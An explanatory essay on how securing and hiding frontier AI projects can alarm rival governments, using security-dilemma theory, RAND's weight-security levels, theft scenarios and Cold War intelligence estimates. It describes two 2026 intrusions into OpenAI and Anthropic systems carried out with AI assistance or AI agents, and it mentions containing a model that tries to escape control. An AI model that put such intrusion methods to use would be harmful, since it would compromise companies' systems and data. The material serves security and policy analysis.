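# How secrecy and tight security around AI projects can provoke rival states

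## What it means to lock down an AI project, and why rivals may take fright

Lockdown is any mix of security hardening, secrecy, classification and state control that keeps an AI project's assets or progress from outsiders. It is usually meant to prevent theft. A leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and anyone who copies its files has the model. But rival governments also watch these projects, because they worry about how advanced AI could affect the balance of power. The measures that stop thieves also stop those governments from learning how far a project has come and what it is for. Scholars of international relations call the general problem the security dilemma and have studied it since 1950.

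If a laboratory in San Francisco stopped publishing its research, required its staff to hold security clearances and kept its best model for internal use, an analyst in Beijing would have to explain this to her government. Several explanations would look much alike to her. The company might think the model is too dangerous to sell, or it might have caught a spy. It might have started working for the Pentagon, or it might be a few months from a system that would let the United States dictate terms to everyone else.

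Parts of the invented laboratory's story are already real. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that people inside them are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Mills's sources give safety as the reason, but a foreign government may not believe them.

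Closed models seem to cause some unease in China, though the evidence is thin. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, describes a government that champions open AI in public but privately fears one American model it cannot access. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, who does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the best AI to everyone and sees no choice but to join the race. Liu is mostly worried about who gets access and about his own career, so his post is better evidence of distrust than of fear of a hidden weapon. The safety explanation is also familiar to Beijing. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks that Anthropic's researchers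 warn about.

### The ladder of measures

Lockdown comes in degrees. Roughly in order of severity, a project's owner can take these steps:

1. Protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary who steals them could erase years of technological advantage and make racing worse. Practice is uneven: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers commit to guarding weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. It also found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.
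2. Protect algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let a developer train a better model with the same computing power. Companies increasingly keep these to themselves for commercial reasons, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that security for them is probably more neglected than security for weights. An employee can carry a method out in her head, so protecting it means vetting people and limiting what each of them knows.
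3. Hide capabilities, by keeping quiet about what a system can do. Withholding a model from customers does not by itself amount to this. Google kept its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public in September 2026, but it announced both the model and the restriction, as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) recounts.
4. Classify the work, so that only people with clearances may see it and the law punishes anyone who talks. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Lock Down the Labs*, argues that the secrets of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, deserve the protection that the United States gives to the blueprints of its B-21 bomber.
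5. Hide the project's existence, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb.
6. Put the project under state control. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note.

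These steps need not happen in order. A company can hide a capability without security clearances, and a government can take over a project openly (the commission published its recommendation). Foreign observers may also wrongly place a private company on the top rung. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go: Chinese military researchers treated the firm's abilities as an extension of American state power. If that habit persists, a rival may treat a company's decision to lock down a project as a decision by Washington.

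### Hiding the method and hiding the capability

Method secrecy means hiding how a system is built, while capability secrecy means hiding what it can do, or that it exists. The Manhattan Project had both until August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima ended the capability secrecy. The United States went on guarding the details of how to build the weapon.

In a similar, recent AI case, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, produced using an unreleased research version of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a problem in number theory, had stood for more than 150 years. Any foreign intelligence service could learn from this that Anthropic had a system able to do mathematics at that level, but not how to build one. It also learned little about what else the system could do, such as breaking into computer networks, so even a spectacular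 demonstration shows only a minimum of what a system can do. By contrast, much of what outsiders know about the general power of the companies' internal models comes from people who talked to Mills. If they had kept quiet, capability secrecy would have been closer to complete.

Method secrecy keeps a rival from copying the leader, while capability secrecy mostly keeps the rival from knowing how far behind it is, which is what a frightened government most wants to find out. It therefore seems attractive for a project to guard its methods but reveal what its systems can do, since this would keep most of the protection and cause less alarm.

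Demonstrating an AI system shows competitors that a line of research works, which can be valuable to someone deciding where to spend. Some capabilities also lose their value once the owner reveals them, because a defender who learns of a flaw in its software will fix it. And a suspicious rival can always wonder whether the project has held back a better system.

### The security dilemma

Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, considered groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each fears attack and gathers power to be safe. That power makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and the cycle continues even if no group wants conquest.

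*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why protective measures cause alarm between states much more than between householders. Bars on a house's windows keep burglars out without threatening the neighbours. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid the coasts and cut off the trade of every other maritime state. Much of the argument over AI lockdown is about whether it only protects, like the bars, or also threatens others, like the navy.

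Jervis's basic model is the Stag Hunt. The best outcome for every hunter is to cooperate and catch a stag. The second best is to chase a rabbit while the others stay at their posts, the third is for everyone to chase rabbits, and the worst is to wait for the stag after someone else has left. Give these outcomes the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, and let *p* be the chance that the other hunter cooperates. Staying is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and leaving is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so a hunter should stay only if *p* is above one half. If being left waiting is much worse, so that its value is −5 instead of 1, he should stay only if *p* is above seven eighths. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the more a state stands to lose by trusting wrongly, the surer it has to be that the other side will cooperate, which is why Jervis thought that fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more than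 anything else.

Secrecy does harm by making each side less confident that the other will cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, that confidence matters because each side does best by cooperating if the other does too. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, better information would change nothing, because each side does best by cheating whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is a "trust dilemma" like the Stag Hunt and not a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they are right, hiding a project's progress does more harm than it appears to. But if each side would grab superintelligence even when sure of the other's restraint, openness would help much less.

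How badly the dilemma bites depends, for Jervis, on two variables. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. A situation is offence-dominant when attacking is easier or cheaper than defending against the attack. Jervis separates two questions here. If a dollar of offence beats a dollar of defence, states get arms races. If it is better to strike first than to absorb a blow, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side planned. The other variable is whether outsiders can tell defensive steps from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm itself in a visibly peaceful way, and an aggressor gives itself away. Together the variables give four worlds:

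| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive steps look alike | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but states' security needs may be compatible |
| Defensive and offensive steps look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; others get warning | Doubly stable |

Beliefs matter here as much as facts. Before 1914, European leaders thought that attackers had a big advantage, and they armed and mobilised accordingly. They learned that trenches and machine guns favoured defenders only after the war had begun.

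Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that states fare worst when attack is moderately easy, rather than faring steadily worse as attack gets easier. When offence is overwhelmingly strong, wars are likely but tend to be short and to do less damage. At intermediate levels, states spend heavily on arms to deter attack, and the wars that do come are longer and more destructive. Trager's evidence is historical, from ancient China to the World Wars, and it is hard to know how far a result about armies applies to AI.

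### Why the locks look the same from outside

A company that wants to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists will encrypt the weights, vet its staff, stop publishing its methods and restrict access. A government that wants to use the model to dominate its rivals will take the same measures. Jervis makes a similar point about physical defenses, noting that criminals as well as policemen wear bulletproof vests, and that Hitler built a line of forts just as France did. Forts can even help a state expand. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected that once fortifications kept France out, the countries of Central Europe would begin to rethink their foreign policies.

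Still, some measures ought to alarm rivals more than others. Guarding weights is much like building a fort, since it keeps intruders out and threatens nobody directly. Hiding a capability is more like carrying a concealed weapon, and Jervis held that weapons which depend on surprise are almost always offensive. The analogy supports treating capability secrecy as more provocative, but it doesn't make method security harmless. Jervis also observed that a state which becomes invulnerable by being stronger than the rest gains a base from which to exploit them. By the same reasoning, tight security should worry rivals more when a laboratory is far ahead of its competitors than when it is level with them.

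Patell and Guest give two reasons why it is hard for a project's owner to reassure rivals by explaining its intentions. First, a promise that binds a country today may not bind it once AI has made it vastly more powerful, because the penalty for breaking the promise will look small beside the gains. Second, intentions change, and so do the people who hold office, so a rival could fully believe the current government and still worry about the next one.

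Tight security need not rule out reassuring rivals, however. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led allied AI project with very high information security that would also make commitments other states could verify. Whether inspectors can verify those commitments without learning the project's secrets is a hard technical question.

### Lead, takeoff speed and decisive advantage

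How much a rival has to fear from a locked-down AI project depends on how much of an advantage the project's lead gives it. The lead is the time a rival would need to reach the project's present capability. A given lead is a larger advantage when takeoff is faster, meaning that AI goes more quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If capability were a single number, a project with a six-month lead would be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubled every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubled every month.

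The lead may also grow. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a feedback loop that worries strategists, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, so a small early advantage widens and rivals are tempted to act before the loop starts.

A decisive advantage is a lead in capability large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Patell and Guest use a stricter definition, which also requires that the holder can keep that position indefinitely, and they say it is far from clear that AI could deliver one. The leader would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could bear. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts fear AI could find an enemy's missile submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures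 would defeat such efforts. But a government can take precautions against a decisive advantage without proof that one is possible. The generals of 1914 likewise acted on a belief in the offensive that turned out to be wrong.

This suggests the hypothesis that lockdown helps when AI progress is fast and attack is easy, but backfires when progress is slower. In a fast takeoff, a project might soon be too far ahead for rivals to catch up without stealing its work, and they have little time to respond to what they cannot see. Where attack is easy, a thief can do great damage before anyone has a defence ready. If progress is slow, the lead being protected is worth less, and rivals have years to suspect the worst and act on it.

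Jervis's theory gives some reason to doubt this. When attack is easy, theft does more harm, but frightened states also arm faster and gain more by striking first. Fast progress has a similar double effect, since a rival that suspects it faces a 64-fold gap rather than a 1.4-fold one has far more reason to act drastically while it still can. The hypothesis holds only if the value of protection rises faster than the danger from fear, which the theory does not guarantee.

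## What theft does to a leading project, and what lockdown prevents

The value of protecting a lead depends on how much of it a thief could take and what the leader would have done with it. In *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay series that contains *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argues that a thief could take nearly all of it, and that a project without a lead will have no time to make its systems safe. This is the best argument for lockdown, though it is stronger for some of a project's assets than for others.

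### What a thief gets

Someone who steals a model's weights pays to run the model but not to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The thief can also use the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

But a stolen model goes out of date. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China would gain little from the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4, because it would still lack the recipe for the next model. A thief can learn part of the recipe from the weights, though people disagree about how much. RAND thought that a thief might infer a model's architecture from the structure of its weights. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that weights alone would help a thief's research much, unless the developer had trained the model on internal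 documents.

A stolen method stays useful for longer than stolen weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a thief with enough computing power, data and engineers can apply it to one generation of models after another. The paper estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result to roughly a third each year, and Aschenbrenner used almost the same figure. At that rate, secrets worth ten times as much computing power represent about two years of the field's progress, and secrets worth a hundred times as much represent about four. Aschenbrenner guessed that American export controls on chips had raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold, so a single leak could offset their effect. He concluded that laboratories had to secure their methods years before their weights, because they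 were already inventing the methods that would produce AGI.

He also predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period is over, and it is hard to say whether he was right.

Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can do the work of AI researchers. A rival that had been far behind could run many copies of it to invent better methods, starting its own feedback loop of AI improving AI, often called an "intelligence explosion". This would give the rival a way to keep up, whereas a rival that stole an ordinary model would fall behind again as the leader moved on.

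How much a thief gains from a stolen model depends on how many copies the thief can run. Aschenbrenner thinks China may be able to build data centres and power stations faster than the United States. If so, a theft that only brought China level might be enough for it to win. That forecast may be wrong, and a thief short of chips would gain less.

### A worked example

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years gives a project a reasonable margin for getting safety right, while a lead of one or two months gives it none. With the longer lead, the project might, for example, spend an extra six months during an intelligence explosion on alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

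Suppose the leading project is 12 months ahead of its rival and both advance at the same pace. The leader has just built an automated researcher and plans to pause for six months to study the model before using it to build a successor. The rival will not pause. If nobody steals anything, the leader will still be six months ahead when it resumes.

Now suppose the rival copies the weights on the first day and needs a month to get them working, which cuts the lead to one month. If the leader pauses for six months anyway, the rival catches up after one month and is five months ahead by the end. To avoid being overtaken, the leader must cut the pause to a month at most, losing five sixths of the time it had set aside for safety.

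A shortage of chips would slow the rival, but the leader would still fall behind during the pause. If the rival advances only half as fast as the leader after drawing level, five months of work will put it ahead by what the leader could do in two and a half. The leader would then need another five months to catch up after resuming work, because the rival would still be advancing.

The leader may also not know about the theft. RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced hacking groups go on for years before anyone discovers them. A leader could pause believing it was still a year ahead when its work had already been stolen, or it might wrongly suspect a theft and skip a pause it had time for. So a project needs security good enough that it can trust its own estimate of its lead.

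A leading project doesn't have to spend its 12-month lead on safety. It could use the time to get further ahead, as a rival government would probably expect. The example shows only that theft takes away the project's choice of how to use its lead.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. They then defined five cumulative security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop. For each level, the table lists that attacker's resources and some of the measures RAND thought necessary.

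| Level | Should usually stop | Typical resources of the attacker | Some of what the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Require more than a password to log in, control and record access, encrypt weights where practical |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Keep weights on servers and off laptops, guard data centres, pay outsiders to find flaws |
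| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Let staff use weights only through software that hinders copying, watch for disloyal insiders, build two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Isolate the weights, limit in hardware how fast data can leave, test employees' integrity, build four layers |
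| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Disconnect stored weights from all outside networks, supervise everyone who has access, use only extremely reliable suppliers, build eight layers |

The limit on how fast data can leave shows how the higher levels work. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes. As an illustration, if hardware allowed only 10 gigabytes a day out of the building, a thief with full control of the computers inside would still need 200 days to remove a two-terabyte file. Some of the experts thought this measure extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

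They disagreed even more about what would stop a state. Some thought level 3 was enough against everybody, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading power. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

Such a limit does not protect methods, since an important idea may fit into a short conversation or be visible on a screen through a window. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore drew up a parallel set of five levels for methods, based on dividing the work so that few people know all of it (compartmentalisation).

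### Where the laboratories stand

Companies don't publish a RAND security level that outsiders have checked, so any placement is a guess. An older estimate, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, was that most laboratories were at level 2 or 3 and that level 5 was perhaps five years of research away. A speaker in *Security*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published when OpenAI's o3 was a recent model, said that the leading laboratories could not withstand a state that made them a priority target. The speaker added that they were not on course even to have the option of level 5. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows the companies' safety plans, reached a similar view and added that every company's safety policy explicitly allows it to abandon its security plans.

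Some of this may be out of date. Work on the top level has begun. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn RAND's definition into requirements for data centres. But writing a standard comes well before meeting it, and two intrusions in 2026 suggest that the companies still had trouble with attackers much weaker than states.

On 25 July, researchers from the security company Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. As rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) recount in *Hacking OpenAI*, they combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public forum with a weakness in its sign-in system, and reached internal code less than 72 hours after their first discovery. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to Jungco (2026) in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*. To prove their access without reading anything sensitive,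 they submitted a harmless proposed change to OpenAI's main internal code repository. They think they could also have reached email and Slack messages through services that employees had connected to their accounts, but they do not report reaching any weights. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after their first report and later paid them $6,500. It objected publicly that the forum, which another company hosts, was outside its bounty programme, and said that the payment covered only the flaw on OpenAI's side.

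The Anthropic case became public in October and is more disputed. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that AI agents run by Cathedral, a months-old security startup, entered Anthropic's systems through other companies' software for sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached pay details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems but said the agents never reached weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral had overstated the findings' importance for national security and had not disclosed all of its testing. Cathedral replied that it had minimized its access to data.

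Neither intrusion shows that a thief could have taken a model, because a company can and should guard its weights far better than its forum or its payroll. The intrusions are stronger evidence that a thief could take a company's methods. Hacktron's three named researchers had studied AI companies for a few months, but their resources look well short of the ten professionals and $1 million that level 3 should withstand. They still reached the repository where a company's methods are likely to be written down, and a foreign intelligence service would have read the code there.

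The Slack messages matter because staff who discuss an unreleased model in ordinary office software may reveal what it can do while its weights are still secure.

Outsiders have also gained access to a restricted model without stealing it. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a group that guessed the online location of Anthropic's model from the company's naming habits, which it knew from a breach at a contractor. The group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still revoke access.

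### What the highest levels cost

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good basic practice, and RAND's experts largely agreed on them. The drawbacks become noticeable at level 3 and severe above it. To protect methods at level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would let staff work remotely only from approved places and require them to report their relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and do without AI coding assistants that run outside the secure site. At level 5, nobody may work remotely, staff may have to live on site, and nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This last rule is especially awkward for AI research, which often advances when someone combines ideas from different areas.

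Recruitment would suffer too. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that government background checks can take months or years, and that by some counts nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Many of them might never pass. Others would go elsewhere. Dean Ball, a policy researcher AI Frontiers interviewed, expects top engineers to join a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota.

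Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work, told AI Frontiers that such fears are exaggerated, because most laboratory work needs no direct access to the full weights and level 5 would restrict only small groups. That is a good answer for weights but less reassuring for methods, which are spread across people, documents and conversations. The 2026 work, which Nevo co-wrote, predicts a sharper conflict between security and productivity for methods.

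RAND doesn't estimate how much these measures would slow research. Aschenbrenner discusses a 10% slowdown and argues that a country is better off working at 90% speed and keeping its advantage than having rivals steal everything. In the example above, working at 90% speed for a year would shorten the leader's lead from 12 months to 10.8, and a six-month pause would still leave it almost five months ahead. But if strict security slowed work by 30% for two years, the lead would fall to 4.8 months, too short for the six-month pause the leader was trying to protect.

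If only one company tightens its security, it also loses ground to its domestic competitors. Aschenbrenner therefore sees a commons problem, in which the country gains if every laboratory accepts the delay but no laboratory wants to go first. His eventual solution is a government project. He also wants security work to start early, because secure buildings and vetting systems take years to set up, and a laboratory that waited until it had a dangerous model would have to either continue without protection or stop while it built some.

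### Security as a condition for slowing down

A project that pauses has a powerful model that it does not yet trust enough to use. If a less careful group can copy that model, the pause holds back only the people who were being careful, whether one company decided to wait or several governments agreed to. Security therefore helps cooperation, which gives even people who dislike Aschenbrenner's talk of winning a race a reason to support it. It also keeps models from terrorists and from states outside any agreement, and some of the same barriers could help contain a model that tried to escape its developer's control.

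In the Stag Hunt, a player who cooperates while the other defects ends up worse off. A government would be especially badly hurt if it agreed not to use a model and a rival then stole and ran that same model. Securing the weights reduces the harm a betrayal does to the victim, so governments can cooperate with less trust.

Better security could also have the opposite effect and encourage racing. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a forum post, observes that a winner whose weights are easy to steal will not stay ahead for long, so protecting them makes winning more valuable and racing more tempting. The post presents this effect as plausible but does not claim that it is likely. The effect depends on a government holding back because it expects its weights to be stolen, whereas Aschenbrenner expects a theft to set off a frantic race. His guess seems better for a theft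 that has already happened, but the post may be right about governments deciding beforehand whether to compete. A rival that can no longer steal the weights may also consider an attack instead.

A more common complaint is that perfect security is impossible, which is probably true. Even the Manhattan Project had Soviet spies inside it, despite its fences and censors. A model that customers use over the internet is harder to protect than a bomb design, because competitors can use distillation, which means training their own models to imitate its answers. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and ensure that nobody could extract its weights.

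Imperfect security can still be worthwhile. Suppose that an unprotected project has a 50% chance of losing its weights, and that its lead is 12 months if it keeps them and one month if it doesn't, for an average of 6.5 months. Suppose also that security shortens the 12-month lead by 1.2 months and cuts the chance of theft only to 30%. The average lead rises to about 7.9 months, and the chance that the leader has enough time for its six-month pause rises from 50% to 70%. With this delay, security increases the average lead as long as it brings the chance of theft below about 44%. Security that causes the 30% slowdown leaves a lead of 4.8 months even if it prevents every theft, which is less than the unprotected average.

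Aschenbrenner similarly argues that laboratories only have to stay ahead of the effort China is actually making. In RAND's scheme, the top states can run more than 100 level-4 operations a year but only a handful at level 5, so most targets never face a level-5 operation. But an automated researcher would be an obvious choice for one of that handful. Partial security is therefore least dependable once a project becomes the most valuable target in the world, which is when Aschenbrenner most fears a theft.

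The other serious objection is that tight security can't stop a rival from training an equally good model without stealing anything. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, according to public reports that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. It did so partly through its own innovations, but it also used distillation, and its low published cost left out earlier research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some methods stay valuable only for weeks before someone else finds them or something better replaces them, while others may stay valuable for years.

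Lockdown is less useful for protecting methods that rivals can discover independently. If a rival would discover a technique in three months anyway, hiding it protects at most three months of lead, which is a small benefit for making researchers live on a guarded site. The case for guarding the weights of an automated researcher is stronger, because a rival that is truly 12 months behind cannot get such a model by having one good idea. But the lead may shrink during those 12 months however good the security is, so a leader planning a long pause has to consider how fast its rival is advancing as well as whether anything has been stolen.

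Independent discovery can also fail. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi, then working in the United States, measured how graphite absorbs neutrons, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe made the same kind of measurement, got it wrong and concluded that graphite would not work in a reactor, so the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner believes this mistake doomed the project, which attributes a lot to one measurement. If Bothe had measured correctly, keeping Fermi's result secret would have made little difference.

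## How a rival judges a project it cannot see

When a laboratory tightens its security, the foreign government watching it still has to judge whether the project is five months or five years from something dangerous, because its ministers need an estimate to set budgets. Its analysts base that estimate on the secrecy itself, the signs that a large project can't hide, and their own assumptions about what the other side wants. During the Cold War, this sometimes gave estimates that were dozens of times too high. At other times secrecy alarmed nobody, or it led to estimates that were much too low.

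### Silence as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much analysts should infer from a laboratory's silence. Suppose a rival's analysts start with a 30% chance that a laboratory is running a crash programme, an all-out effort to gain a decisive advantage as fast as possible. The laboratory then stops publishing. The analysts think a laboratory with a crash programme would go silent 90% of the time, and one without would do so 30% of the time, perhaps to protect trade secrets.

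Imagine 100 laboratories like this one. Thirty have crash programmes, and 27 of those go silent. Of the 70 without, 21 go silent. So 27 of the 48 silent laboratories have a crash programme, and the estimate rises from 30% to 56%:

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

If the laboratory had kept publishing, the rival's estimate of the chance that it had a crash programme would have fallen to about 6%, because only 3 of the 52 laboratories that keep publishing have one.

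If a law forces all 100 advanced laboratories to keep silent, a rival can learn nothing from their silence, and its estimate stays at 30%. That is less alarming than the 56% it would assign to a silent laboratory if each could decide for itself whether to publish. But the law also rules out the 6% estimate, because a laboratory with nothing to hide can no longer publish to distinguish itself from one with a crash programme.

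The 56% estimate depends on how often the analysts think an innocent laboratory would go silent. Silence raises the estimate only to 33% if they think this happens 80% of the time, but to 79% if they think it happens 10% of the time. Two intelligence services could disagree by that much about the same laboratory just because one knew more about the AI business. Leading companies already withhold methods for commercial reasons, so silence about methods should now count as weak evidence. It would be harder to find an innocent explanation for a company that suddenly stopped selling products.

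A new secrecy law can also be evidence of a crash programme. The rival's estimate should stay at 30% only if the government would have passed the law with or without such a programme. If governments with something to hide are more likely to pass such laws, the rival should raise its estimate as soon as the law appears, much as it would if a single laboratory went quiet.

Continued publication does not always reassure a rival, because a crash programme could keep sending harmless papers to journals as cover. If half of all crash programmes did this, continued publication would lower the rival's estimate of the probability of a crash programme only to 23%, rather than to 6%.

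### Why planners assume the worst

A government decides how to act on an estimate by weighing the harm each mistake would do. Suppose that preparing for a rival's crash programme means a loss of 10 units, and that being caught unprepared by one means a loss of 100. Preparing is then worthwhile when the chance of a crash programme is above 10%. The estimates of 56% and 30% are both above that threshold, and only the 6% estimate that follows continued publication is below it. So the government always prepares under the blanket secrecy rule, but without the rule it does not prepare in the 52 cases out of 100 where the laboratory keeps publishing. For a cautious government, losing the reassurance that publication can give matters more than the extra alarm that silence causes.

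If being caught unprepared would do 1,000 units of harm, the threshold drops to 1%, and even a laboratory that keeps publishing won't reassure anyone. This is a problem for people who hope voluntary openness will calm a race to superintelligence. A government that thinks it could permanently lose its independence will want much better evidence than a steady flow of papers.

Insuring against an unlikely disaster is often sensible, but an estimate becomes misleading when analysts build the insurance into it. CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes how this happened during the Cold War. It was up to policymakers to decide whether American policy should address the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one, but nobody directly asked the question, and analysts sometimes decided it for them by leaning towards the worst plausible case. They reasoned that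 an underestimate could bring defeat, whereas an overestimate would only mean spending too much on defence.

A minister who receives such an estimate may not know that it already includes a safety margin, and may add another. The reasoning also treats the other side's plans as fixed, but in a security dilemma they change in response to one's own, so an overestimate can do much more harm than wasting money.

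A common explanation for high estimates is that agencies get more blame for missing a threat than for imagining one. The evidence for this is mixed. Tetlock and Mellers say in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011) that critics blame agencies for both errors. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, they give an American example of each: the failure to predict the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Which error draws more blame probably depends on what frightened people most recently.

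Analysts may also overestimate a rival's progress even when they have no fear of blame. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, meaning that they believed things that were not true. The general public has many of the same biases, so incentives inside agencies can't fully explain them. The officials were not estimating the progress of secret AI projects, and none of them worked for China or Russia, but nothing in the finding suggests that it applies only to the countries studied.

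### What a large project cannot hide

An advanced AI project needs many specialised chips, buildings to house them, electricity and skilled people. It is hard to hide all of these from a government with satellites and a few analysts, but each sign leaves much about the project uncertain.

| Sign | How outsiders can follow it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Power use | Grid connections, generators on site, waste heat in infrared images | Whether the machines are training a new model or serving customers |
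| Construction | Satellite photographs, building permits, orders for cooling equipment | Which models will run there, and for whom |
| Chip purchases | Company accounts, customs records, chipmakers' sales | Smuggled or rented chips, and how well the owner uses them |
| Hiring | Job advertisements, researchers who change employer or stop publishing | What the recruits do once they are inside |
| Released products | Anyone can buy and test them | Better models that the company has kept back |

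A visible sign changes an estimate only if an innocent project would be less likely to show it. Suppose the analysts who reached 56% then find a giant data centre. A laboratory with a crash programme would have one 95% of the time, but a successful chatbot company would have one 90% of the time, so the discovery raises the estimate only to 58%. The analysts would learn more if fifty leading researchers moved to a guarded site in the desert, because a chatbot company has little reason to send them there.

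The absence of a sign can be more useful than its presence. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, so a country with no large data centres, and no access to anyone else's, probably has no crash programme. If a project has data centres, analysts can try to estimate the most its chips could have produced.

If a project's methods are secret, its electricity supply is an unreliable guide to the most it can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better methods bring a threefold gain each year. At that rate, a project two years ahead of the published methods could get nine times as much out of the same building, and a rival that measured its electricity supply exactly could still misjudge the project by that factor.

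Rivals can learn from a released product that its developer had a capability by a certain date, but they can't be sure of the hidden lag, the time between a developer having a capability internally and rivals being able to observe it. If companies always released models three months after finishing them, a rival would know that each new release was three months old. A company that instead keeps its best models for internal use lengthens the lag without telling anyone by how much. The rival then has to guess both how long the lag is and how fast capability has grown during it.

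### The feared German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop atomic bombs. There was good reason to worry, because two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had recently discovered nuclear fission, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Germany did have a nuclear project. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts how the physicist Kurt Diebner used the army draft to bring leading physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, into it from September 1939.

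The Allies couldn't see how far Germany's nuclear project had got. In 1942 German officials decided against an all-out effort, partly because they expected a bomb to come too late to affect the war. The United States didn't know this and was expanding the Manhattan Project at the time. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

Einstein regretted his part in the atomic bomb, saying he would have done nothing for it had he known the Germans would fail to build one. Newsweek printed the remark in 1947, and *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes it. He may have been too hard on himself. His letter to Roosevelt led at first only to modest research, and the large programme came more than two years later, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible.

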